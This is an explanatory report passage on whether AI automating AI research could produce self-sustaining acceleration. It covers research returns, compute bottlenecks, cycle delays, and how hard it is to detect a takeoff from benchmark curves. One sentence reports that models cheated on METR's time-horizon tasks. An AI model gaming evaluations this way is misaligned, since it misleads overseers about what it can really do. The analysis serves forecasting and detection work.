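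Forethought then adjusts these figures for today's AI. Better training methods combine with better ways of using a trained model, which could raise *r* by up to a factor of two. Software progress also gives models new abilities that measures of efficiency miss, which could plausibly double *r* again. With these adjustments, Forethought's best guess is about 1 to 4. But computing power grew throughout the period the estimates cover, and some of the progress may have depended on that growth, so Forethought lowers its guess to about 0.5 to 2 for the case where computing power is fixed. The adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and each is large enough to move an estimate across the threshold.

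Evidence from a single task can also mislead. Frontier hardening seemed close to zero over part of the NanoGPT speedrun, which taken alone would imply a very large *r*.

Another difficulty is that using a single *r* implies that enough weak researchers can match any strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) points out the odd consequence that some number of first-year computer science students would have to do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

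Tadepalli's model instead divides research into tasks and requires AI to improve in two ways. Efficiency gains let the same chips do more work on tasks that AI can already perform. Capability gains let AI take over tasks that previously required people. If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks eventually limit progress. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of computing power has to cover more and more tasks. Each kind of improvement therefore has its own return, similar to *r*, and both returns must exceed 1 for acceleration to sustain itself.

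Tadepalli estimates the return for efficiency at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The return for capability, estimated using METR's time horizons, is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. In a simulation that repeatedly drew values for the uncertain inputs, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of draws. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of draws, so it is the more likely obstacle.

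The 49% depends heavily on how fast efficiency is currently improving, and published estimates of that rate differ by about a factor of ten. No draws in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress met both conditions, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. Knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. The model includes the computing power that runs AI researchers but not the computing power their experiments need, so the 49% isn't an overall probability of takeoff.

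### Computing power as a bottleneck

Adding more AI researchers could speed up AI research very little, however good their ideas were, if they all had to share a fixed amount of computing power for experiments.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) found that the effect of compute bottlenecks on the condition for self-sustaining acceleration depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace computing power in research.

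If the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce computing power by thinking harder about which experiments to run, and the condition is still λ > β. If the elasticity is exactly 1, the condition becomes λ(1 − γ) > β, where γ is the weight of computing power in research and 1 − γ is the weight of labour. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, labour's weight would have to be more than five sixths to meet this condition.

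If the elasticity is below 1, fixed computing power caps useful research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Progress could then keep accelerating only if β were negative, meaning that ideas got easier to find as research advanced. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible because a constant human workforce could then produce an intelligence explosion without any AI researchers.

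One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power is based on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek combined the two between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the laboratories used much more of it per employee. The estimate was 2.58, which implies that labour can easily replace computing power.

They then counted experiments close to the scale of the largest models, instead of raw computing power. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though computation became cheaper. With this measure, the estimate was −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

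Both estimates come from the same 27 observations, each covering one laboratory in one year, and the data have serious gaps. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, although the second estimate is supposed to show how laboratories adjusted that number. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

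Forethought had discussed the bottleneck earlier in 2025 and suggested several ways around it. One is that better algorithms reduce the computing power an experiment needs. If anyone could train a system the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher could run experiments of that size. But this doesn't get around the bottleneck in Whitfill and Wu's second model, because the same algorithms also make the frontier AI system more powerful, so a near-frontier experiment still takes the same share of the available computing power. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether experiments have to be near the frontier to be useful.

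Another suggestion is to experiment on small models and extrapolate. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed ability to extrapolate multiplies the number of useful experiments once but doesn't change the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. To keep a takeoff going, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, first from models trained with a ten-thousandth of the computing power and then from models trained with a hundred-thousandth.

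Forethought also expects AI researchers to design better experiments, catch bugs before an experiment runs, and stop it as soon as the result is clear. They could concentrate on work that needs little computing power, such as improving prompts and the software around a model. These savings are plausible, but nobody has measured whether they could keep growing as fast as the supply of AI labour.

Training computing power could be a bottleneck too. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones. In pre-training, the main phase of training a language model, one estimate is 2.5 times a year at frontier scale but only 1.5 times at small scale. They illustrate an extreme case with the formula

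capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *T* is training computing power and min(*A*, *T*) is the smaller of the two quantities. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* further to 1,000 adds nothing until the laboratory has more computing power.

Past progress might also have favoured large models because companies were building ever larger ones. If computing power were fixed, researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, but the historical pattern can't show how much they would find. Academic labs already do this kind of research to some extent.

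An experiment could help settle the dispute over labour and experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories randomly give teams different amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling either alone would help little but doubling both would help a lot, computing power would be a serious bottleneck.

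Acceleration could still occur with a weak software loop, because computing power is unlikely to stay fixed. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes two further loops, one in which AI improves chip technology and another in which it improves chip production. These loops could drive acceleration together with software, but they are slower because building a chip factory takes longer than training a model.

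### The September 2026 calibration

Cunningham and colleagues rearrange their condition into a product that researchers can try to measure:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1.

The return to research is λ/β. The other two factors are elasticities. Each equals 1 in the simple model above, because 1% more efficiency supplies 1% more AI labour. In reality AI does only part of the research, so both elasticities have to be estimated.

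Cunningham and colleagues take the return to research to be 1. They use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year and assume that research effort does too, since staff at leading laboratories and the supply of AI chips have both grown at about that rate.

To measure the effect of efficiency on capability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Across models, the index rises by about 6.5 points each time training computing power grows by a factor of e (about 2.72), or about 4.5 points per doubling. They assume that a gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as an equal gain in computing power, so they also use 6.5 points for each time efficiency grows by a factor of e.

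They have almost no direct evidence for the remaining factor, how much one ECI point raises research effort, so they calculate how large it would have to be. Since 1/(1 × 6.5) is about 0.15, each point would have to raise research effort by about 15%.

Tripling efficiency in a year adds about seven ECI points. In the past, efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year. To keep up that pace without more staff or computing power, the seven points would have to triple research effort, which takes about 15% per point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

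They compare this bar of 15% per point with a rough estimate of the actual rise in productivity. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, engineers at Anthropic reported a fourfold uplift. A fourfold rise spread evenly over 16 points is (ln 4)/16, or about 9% per point. This is below 15%, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback was not strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration over this period.

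That conclusion is sensitive to the growth rates. They cite a more recent estimate that algorithmic progress is tenfold a year, counting improvements to every stage of building a model. The first row of the table is their own calibration, and the other rows apply their formula to different rates.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Return to research | Rise in research effort needed per ECI point |
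|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 3 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 3 times | 2.1 | 7% |
| 10 times | 5 times | 1.4 | 11% |
| 3 times | 5 times | 0.7 | 23% |

With tenfold progress and research effort still tripling, the bar falls to about 7%, which the estimated 9% would clear. If research effort were growing fivefold, the bar would be 11% and the estimate would fall short again. Faster growth in effort is quite possible, because OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding with AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

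Tenfold progress is also hard to reconcile with the figure of 6.5. Together they imply that better algorithms alone add about 15 ECI points a year. Training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year, which would add another nine or ten points. Yet Anthropic's models took more than a year to gain 16 points from both sources combined. This is only one company's record, but if efficiency is growing tenfold a year, each gain in efficiency probably adds less capability than the calibration assumes. A smaller effect would raise the threshold again.

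The estimate of 9% is probably too high as well. Cunningham and colleagues say the fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate. Engineers assessed their own productivity, and a METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would lower the estimate to about 4% per point.

They also note that when people work faster, research output rises by less than the uplift suggests, because labour is only one input to research. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour has a weight of one third in research, quadrupling it raises total effort by only about 59%, or 3% per ECI point, which would be well below every bar in the table.

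However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. Suppose that uplift grew from nothing to twofold over the first 11 points and from twofold to fourfold over the last five. The average would still be 9%, but each of the last five points would have added about 14%, just short of the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is probably increasing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. To know how close it was to the threshold, a laboratory would therefore have to measure the gain from each new model separately.

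## How long each cycle takes, and why crossing the threshold may not show

The condition for self-sustaining acceleration leaves out delay. Its underlying equations assume that a better algorithm increases the supply of AI labour as soon as someone discovers it. In practice, a laboratory has to test the algorithm, train a successor system with it and put that system to work before the discovery can speed up research.

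### Why a loop moves in steps

Generation time is the time between an improvement in an AI system and the better successor that improvement leads to. Ord borrowed the term from the study of populations, diseases and nuclear chain reactions, where it means the average time one person, infection or fission takes to produce the next.

An improvement only takes effect at the end of a cycle, so capability rises in steps. Ord compares this to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume jumps every tenth of a second. People often don't hear steps that short, and a smooth equation describes them well enough. In AI research, the steps can last months or years, and a smooth equation can give the wrong answer.

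Generation times differ greatly between parts of AI development. Ord's examples range from seconds for redesigning the software around a model, to months for improving pre-training, to decades for inventing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips. He expects the quickest loops to run out of gains soon if nothing else improves, because they affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research.

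### Growth that is faster than exponential but stays finite

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop in which each cycle is shorter than the last. Suppose AIs do all the work of making computers faster, and they run on the computers they improve. The first doubling of computing speed takes them two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. Infinitely many doublings take 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4 years, so computing speed becomes infinite after four years.

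The result depends on cycles that can shrink forever. The following table shows what happens if no cycle can take less than three months.

| Doublings completed | Speed compared with the start | Years needed, no minimum cycle | Years needed, three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 4 times | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 8 times | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 4 | 16 times | 3.75 | 3.75 |
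| 5 | 32 times | 3.88 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 64 times | 3.94 | 4.25 |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 3.996 | 5.25 |

The two histories are identical for three and three-quarter years. After that, the loop with a minimum cycle time grows sixteenfold a year, which is extremely fast but only exponential. An observer in year three would see the same acceleration in both cases, so could not tell whether a minimum lay ahead.

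Ord proves that if every cycle takes at least some fixed time, however short, capability is finite on every date, however large the gains are. This is because only a finite number of cycles can finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still be faster than exponential. For example, if each cycle adds the square of the current level, a system that starts at 2 goes to 6, then 42, then 1,806. In a continuous version of the same rule, capability reaches infinity halfway through the first cycle.

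Shrinking cycles don't guarantee singular growth either. If successive cycles take 12 months, 6, 4, 3 and so on (12 divided by the cycle number), their length approaches zero, but the total time still grows without limit. The first hundred cycles take just over five years and the first thousand about seven and a half. For singular growth, the lengths of all the cycles must add up to a finite time, which Ord calls the Zeno condition. Capability must also grow without limit, but the gain from each cycle can keep shrinking. Whether growth is singular therefore depends more on the length of the cycles than on the size of the gains.

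Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, reach a similar conclusion with a smooth equation that includes a delay, *D*:

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*(*t*)^(1−β) × (*kA*(*t* − *D*))^λ.

This is Jones's equation with AI labour supplied by the systems of a time *D* ago, where *c* and *k* are constants. During any period of length *D*, the laboratory's AI labour comes from systems that already exist by the time the period begins, so capability can't become infinite within it. The same is true of every later period, so any fixed delay prevents a singularity, however large *r* (the ratio λ/β) is.

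For illustration, Li and colleagues use an *r* of about 1.39 and software that initially doubles in efficiency about every four and a half months. Without a delay, efficiency becomes infinite after about 17 months. With a three-month delay it never does, but its logarithm eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that pace, a thousandfold gain becomes a millionfold gain in a little over six months, and a trillionfold gain about six months later. Knowing that efficiency stays finite therefore doesn't help much in judging how dangerous the growth would be. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

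Some economic models still produce singularities on short timescales. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy with fully automated software research and 5% automation in other research sectors, and gets a singularity within six years. As with other singular models, the equations would stop applying before the singularity. A well-known precedent is the curve that Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted in 1960 to two thousand years of world population, which reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within about a decade of their paper.

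Researchers still disagree about how short cycles could get. Forethought argues that more efficient algorithms could keep making training runs and experiments faster. But if a new algorithm halves the computation needed to train a model, the laboratory can either finish the same model in half the time or spend the same time training a better one, which wouldn't shorten the cycle. Ord expects training time to reach a minimum eventually, and Forethought doesn't claim that it could fall forever. In practice, how long that minimum is matters more than whether it exists, because a minimum of one day would still allow far faster progress than a minimum of three months.

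### Shrinking doubling times and shrinking cycles

A doubling time measures how quickly capability grows, whatever the number of cycles involved. Ord relates it to generation time as follows:

doubling time = generation time ÷ log₂(gain per cycle),

where the gain is the factor by which capability rises in one cycle. A six-month cycle that quadruples capability has a doubling time of three months.

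The invented loops below have exactly the same doubling times, but only loop B is heading for a singularity.

| Cycle | Loop A: length and gain | Loop B: length and gain | Doubling time in both loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months, 2 times | 6 months, 2 times | 6 months |
| 2 | 6 months, 4 times | 3 months, 2 times | 3 months |
| 3 | 6 months, 16 times | 1.5 months, 2 times | 1.5 months |
| 4 | 6 months, 256 times | 0.75 months, 2 times | 0.75 months |

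If the patterns continued, loop B would reach infinity after 12 months. Loop A would have grown eightfold by then and about 33,000-fold after two years, but it would always remain finite. A shrinking doubling time is therefore a sign of acceleration but not of singular growth. In Ord's example, monthly growth rises from 10% to 20% to 30%. If it kept rising by 10 points a month for a year, capability would reach about 310 times its starting level, and continuing the pattern would never produce a singularity.

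Cycles can also get shorter while progress slows. Suppose a laboratory improves its models by 60% every six months, which is a doubling time of about nine months. If it switches to monthly updates that each add 6%, the generation time falls from six months to one, but the doubling time rises to about 12 months. More frequent releases are therefore weak evidence of a takeoff unless each release still brings a large enough gain.

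People outside a laboratory can estimate doubling times from the models it releases, but they can't easily measure generation time, which requires knowing when an improvement was made and when a system containing it began to help with research. Release dates are a poor substitute because companies often use new models internally before releasing them. Ord suggests requiring frontier laboratories to report their generation times, particularly for pre-training and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

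He also describes a plausible sequence in which growth accelerates only for a while. Progress starts out exponential at the pace of human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, cycles get shorter and the growth rate rises, but it rises more and more slowly as cycles approach their minimum length. Growth then settles into a much faster exponential, and later slows as capability nears some ceiling. Someone who began measuring after the growth rate had levelled off would find it steady, although most of the change in pace had already happened.

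### How slowly a crossing shows

Delay also limits how quickly a loop above the threshold can amplify its gains. Suppose a lucky discovery puts a laboratory 1% ahead of where it would otherwise have been, and the recursive reproduction number, *R*, is 1.2. At best, that lead grows to 1.2% after one cycle, 1.44% after two and 1.73% after three. It doubles after about 3.8 cycles, or about 1.9 years if each cycle takes half a year.

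Burtsev derives this limit from a model in which AI's help with research arrives after a delay τ. When research is very fast, the lead grows at a rate that approaches

ln(*R*)/τ.

For *R* = 1.2 and τ = 0.5 years, the rate is about 0.36 a year, so the doubling time is 1.9 years. Halving the delay to three months halves the doubling time to about 0.95 years. More staff and computing power can bring a laboratory closer to this limit but can't take it past unless they shorten the delay.

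At slower research speeds, a lead takes much longer to double. In Burtsev's model the rate of amplification, *m*, is the solution of

*m* + *v*σ = *v*σ*R* × e^(−*m*τ),

where *v* is the current speed of progress on a logarithmic scale and σ is frontier hardening. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, *v* is about 1.1. With σ = 0.5, *R* = 1.2 and a half-year delay, *m* comes out at about 0.083 a year, so a small lead takes more than eight years to double. Acceleration would gradually raise *v* and shorten this time, but the first years above the threshold would look much like the last years below it. Burtsev concludes that the slope of a benchmark curve can't identify the crossing, because a laboratory below the threshold can progress quickly and one above it can progress slowly.

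A loop just above the threshold can be slow even without delay. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a spread of values for *r* based on a published estimate, whose 90% range is about 0.73 to 2.09. Among the values above 1, the median time to a singularity in the model without delay is about 17 months, but 15% of cases take more than five years and 7% take more than ten.

They also calculate how many improvements an observer would need to see to tell whether the pace of improvement is steady or rising. In their model, improvements of equal size arrive at random intervals, and the average pace either stays constant or rises with each improvement. The observer knows the original pace and how much each improvement would raise it, and accepts a 5% chance of error either way. If every improvement doubles efficiency, the observer needs roughly eight or nine. By then efficiency has grown several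 hundredfold, and only about a tenth of the expected time to the singularity is left. If every improvement adds just 1%, their formula gives about 130, by which point efficiency has grown less than fourfold and about 60% of the expected time is left.

Tracking the many small improvements inside a laboratory could therefore give a much earlier warning than tracking a few large model releases. Real observers would need to see more improvements than these figures suggest, because they don't know the original pace or the expected acceleration and would struggle to decide what counts as one improvement.

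### Crossings that never look like a takeoff

Burtsev ran simulations with several strengths of feedback, measuring capability on a scale from 0, today's level, to 1, the most that current research methods can reach. He put artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Research gets harder as capability approaches 1. At the start, only half of AI's potential help survives testing, training and deployment, but this share rises towards 100%. The delay is always half a year.

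He set the no-feedback pace so that AGI arrives after 24 years, in 2050, broadly in line with expert surveys. Nobody has measured the real strength of the feedback, so the dates in the table, like those in his scenarios for groups of laboratories, are illustrations, not forecasts. The peak reproduction numbers follow from his formula.

| Scenario | Peak reproduction number | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Years between them |
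|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Weak supercriticality | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

"Weak supercriticality" crosses the threshold without looking like a takeoff. The reproduction number starts at 0.75, passes 1 after about three years, and peaks at 1.06. It falls below 1 again after nearly eight years, about five years before AGI. Burtsev's equations imply that the speed of progress rises by only about 1% over the whole period above the threshold.

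Progress in this scenario runs at nearly the same speed from the start until AGI. The scale is logarithmic, so this steady speed would look like the familiar exponential trend on a graph of efficiency. Without feedback, the speed would have fallen to a quarter of its starting value by the time capability reached the AGI level. Because the feedback prevents this slowdown, an observer would notice its effect only by knowing how much harder the research had become. Feedback also helps before and after the brief crossing, so the crossing alone doesn't account for the earlier dates.

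In "Smooth scaling", the reproduction number peaks at 0.18, far below the threshold, so every gain quickly dies away. AGI still arrives 2.7 years earlier than it would without feedback, and superintelligence about 22 years earlier. A laboratory could therefore correctly report that it was far below the threshold while AI was bringing both dates forward by years.

An observer who judges the strength of the feedback only by when AGI arrives can also underestimate how much two scenarios differ. AGI arrives 4.5 years earlier in the "transient takeoff" scenario than in "weak supercriticality", but superintelligence arrives almost 14 years earlier, because the feedback has had longer to compound by then.

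In all the scenarios, the reproduction number eventually falls because the ceiling is fixed and research near it becomes extremely hard. A new kind of model or training method could raise the ceiling and make research easier again. Burtsev notes that the system could then cross the threshold several times, with each new approach producing a surge that ends when its gains run out. Falling below the threshold once would not mean the danger of a takeoff had passed.

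### Which loop would show first

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, March 2025) gives the following rough estimates for the software loop and the two slower chip loops, leaving aside regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

| What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that this loop alone could keep accelerating |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a leading model; much less for changes to a finished model | 50% |
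| Chip technology | Many months to bring new technology into factories and print a stock of chips | 65% |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% |

The first signs would probably appear in software. Laboratories can automate software work with data they already produce, without robots or outside suppliers, and the improvements feed back into further research sooner. But Forethought thinks the software loop is the least likely to sustain itself. The slower loops have stronger feedback. For example, past chip research produced about five doublings in computing power per dollar for each doubling of research inputs, although Forethought expects a smaller return from adding AI researchers alone.

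A strong loop with a long delay can eventually match a weak one with a short delay. Suppose a software loop has a reproduction number of 1.1 and a three-month delay, and a chip loop has a reproduction number of 2 and a two-year delay. After one year, the software loop has completed four cycles and could have increased a small lead by 46%, while the chip loop has not finished its first cycle. After two years, the software lead could be about 2.1 times its original size and the chip lead 2 times. Comparing the loops after one year would therefore badly underestimate the chip loop.

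The delays also vary within each loop. A factory can often start printing a new Nvidia chip design straight away, but a better printing machine from the Dutch company ASML has to be built and installed first. Forethought expects AI developers to use up the quickest improvements before turning to slower ones, and to look for ways to shorten the delays.

A software surge might therefore end well before a larger acceleration begins. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software improves about a thousandfold and then slows, and the chip loops drive progress later. In another, the software and chip technology loops together are too weak to keep progress accelerating, so all three loops are needed. Progress then starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024, because factories take so long to build, and capability eventually doubles within months or less. An observer could not tell from the initial growth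 rate that anything had changed.

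## What progress curves can and cannot reveal

People outside the laboratories must judge whether a takeoff has begun mostly from the scores of released models plotted against time. A steeper curve may mean that AI has begun to speed up its own development, but companies may also have bought more chips, found a better training method or trained their models to do well on the tests. A steady curve doesn't rule out a takeoff, because automated AI research can cross the threshold well before progress visibly speeds up.

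### Looking for a break in the trend

A test for acceleration compares how well a constant rate of improvement and a changing rate fit the same scores. Suppose the best scores, recorded every six months, are 100, 107, 115, 122, 137 and 152. The best-fitting straight line rises by about 20 points a year. The first and last scores lie well above it, and the fourth lies more than five points below it. Two joined lines, rising by 15 points a year and then by 30, pass within half a point of every score.

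Two lines that meet at a break always fit a progress curve at least as well as one straight line, because they can have either the same slope or different slopes. An analyst therefore has to ask how often a constant rate of progress with ordinary noise would produce an equally convincing bend. This happens more often when the analyst picks the date of the break after seeing the data, since that is like trying every date and keeping the one that fits best.

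An acceleration also takes time to show up in a progress curve. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has recently risen by about 15 points a year. If that rate doubled to 30, the best score would be 2.5 points above the old trend after two months. Epoch's revisions can move a score by up to a point between editions, so a 2.5-point gap would be visible but not decisive. A smaller acceleration would take much longer to produce the same gap.

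| New rate compared with the old | ECI points a year | Time until the gap reaches 2.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 16.5 | 20 months |
| 1.3 times | 19.5 | 6.7 months |
| 2 times | 30 | 2 months |
| 4 times | 60 | 20 days |

Real observers would usually need longer, because companies release leading models at irregular intervals. Two months can pass without one, and a single unusually strong release can produce the gap without any change in the underlying pace of progress.

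### A simulated acceleration

A single benchmark is a poor instrument for this test, because its scores bunch up near zero and near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe how the ECI combines many benchmarks instead. They assume that

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores respond to the difference between them. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%.

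If α is 2, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. One more unit of capability raises the score to 88%, and the next unit raises it only to 98%. Someone watching only this benchmark would think progress had slowed sharply, although capability had risen by the same amount each time. Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities and difficulties together from 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

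To test how quickly this method could detect an acceleration, the researchers simulated AI progress that sped up at a date they chose. Before that date, capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, the rate they had measured for real frontier models. New benchmarks kept getting harder at their old rate even after capability sped up. The researchers gave each simulated model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, then discarded scores very close to zero or 100%. From the remaining scores, they estimated each model's capability, found the best-fitting date for a break in the frontier trend and compared the slopes on either side. They counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the slopes exceeded a set threshold.

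With moderate noise, the test detected a doubling of the rate of progress within two to three months if every model sped up. Noise had the largest effect on the delay. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. An eightfold acceleration was no quicker to detect than a twofold one, perhaps because the test needs several new frontier models to fit a second line, however steep that line is.

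The test also raised many false alarms. When capability rose at a constant rate, the test still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If a real acceleration were under way in 10 of every 100 periods and the test caught all 10, it would also raise about 34 false alarms in the other 90, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be right. Ho and colleagues recommend using the test to flag cases for further investigation, and call their detection method "fairly *ad hoc*".

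The artificial world was also tidier than the real one because it always had new benchmarks of suitable difficulty. Few real models do well on the newest benchmarks, so the difficulty of these benchmarks is hard to estimate, and Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated it.

### What the published series show

When Ho and colleagues ran the same test on real models, the best fit had a break in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after it, or 1.95 times as fast. This is just short of their twofold threshold, so the test would not have counted the largest known change in the series as an acceleration.

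Epoch's figures for the ECI, which uses the same method on a different scale, are consistent with this. Epoch estimates that the index rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. From September 2024 to September 2026, it rose an average of about 14 points a year. The public index therefore shows one acceleration, in 2024, followed by roughly two years at a steady rate.

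METR's time horizons also rose faster from 2024, but the size of the change depends on where the fit begins. METR's January 2026 estimates gave a doubling time of 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Over a year, these rates multiply the time horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17. This pattern is consistent with accelerating progress. However, a fit that begins later uses fewer models, and an analyst who chooses the starting date after seeing the curve can make the acceleration look larger. A correction METR made in March also lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

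The series is now hard to extend. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because its current set has too few tasks that long. A model that completes nearly all the longest tasks could have a horizon of 20 hours or 200, and the results would look much the same. An acceleration could therefore begin without appearing in the series.

Cheating adds another uncertainty. In June 2026, METR estimated a shorter time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when it counted attempts involving cheating as failures than when it counted them as successes. The curve could therefore bend because models cheat more or less often, or because evaluators score cheating differently, even if models' capabilities stay the same.

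### Other reasons for a steeper curve

More computing power is the simplest explanation for an acceleration other than feedback from AI, but the growth required limits how much it can explain. Growth in training computation already adds nine or ten ECI points a year. For computing power alone to raise the ECI's pace from 15 points a year to 30, training computation would have to grow about 45-fold a year, which would be difficult to hide. A smaller rise in its growth rate could still explain part of an acceleration, and Cunningham and colleagues note that data on the computation used to train models have been scarce since 2024.

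Companies can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, on the blog noahpinion, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas argue that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it has cost more than the last. If so, some of the acceleration came from larger budgets. To estimate how much, an analyst would have to convert spending into a quantity of research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues point out that no existing price index suits AI research, because computing power gets cheaper quickly while wages do not. A laboratory could therefore be buying much more research than before even if its annual spending stayed the same.

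New training methods probably explain much of the change in 2024. Every model that raised the ECI frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first of these models, o1, in September 2024, several months after the estimated break, but the fitted date is only approximate. Researchers developed this method before there was clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive, so the steeper slope is weak evidence of feedback from AI. The slope could also return to its old value once laboratories learn to use the method well.

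Ho and colleagues also tested another possibility, benchmark-specific training. They divided recent benchmarks by whether any leading laboratory had publicly reported a score on them. If companies were training for the benchmarks they report, their models should look more capable on that set. They did, by 0.12 units, or about two months of progress. But random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large, so the difference was not statistically significant.

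This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison doesn't directly address acceleration. The gap would make the curve steeper only if it grew over time, since a constant gap of two months would raise the whole curve equally. The test combined models from different dates, so it doesn't show whether the gap grew. A benchmark that no company advertises could also resemble one that companies train for.

The mix of benchmarks also matters. Claude models did better than the method predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. If an index adds more coding benchmarks, a company that specialises in coding will appear to speed up.

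### Progress measured as a remainder

To estimate how much AI progress comes from better algorithms, analysts usually subtract the effect of computing power and attribute the rest to algorithms. Economists measure an economy's technological progress in much the same way, as the growth that remains after they account for labour and capital. This remainder, called the residual, includes everything the analyst failed to measure.

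It also depends on how much the analyst subtracts. Ho and colleagues write capability as

*C* = *k* × ln(*F*) + *b*,

where *F* is the computation used in training, *k* is the gain in capability each time *F* grows by a factor of about 2.72, and *b* is the contribution of algorithms. They estimated *k* from families of models that a company had trained with the same method at different sizes, so that differences in algorithms would not interfere. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave three answers. A fourth estimate used every model whose training computation was known.

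| Models used to estimate *k* | *k* | Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 0.22 | 2.7 times |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 times |
| Llama | 0.18 | 5 times |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times |

If *k* is smaller, computing power explains less of the progress and algorithms explain more. The average of the three families implies sixfold annual growth in algorithmic efficiency, but the full range runs from no growth to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 estimate, though they found no strong reason to exclude it.

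Comparing individual models is even less reliable. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly, but used about a fifth of the training computation. Treating this difference as a month of algorithmic progress and extrapolating it would imply that efficiency grows by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, each year.

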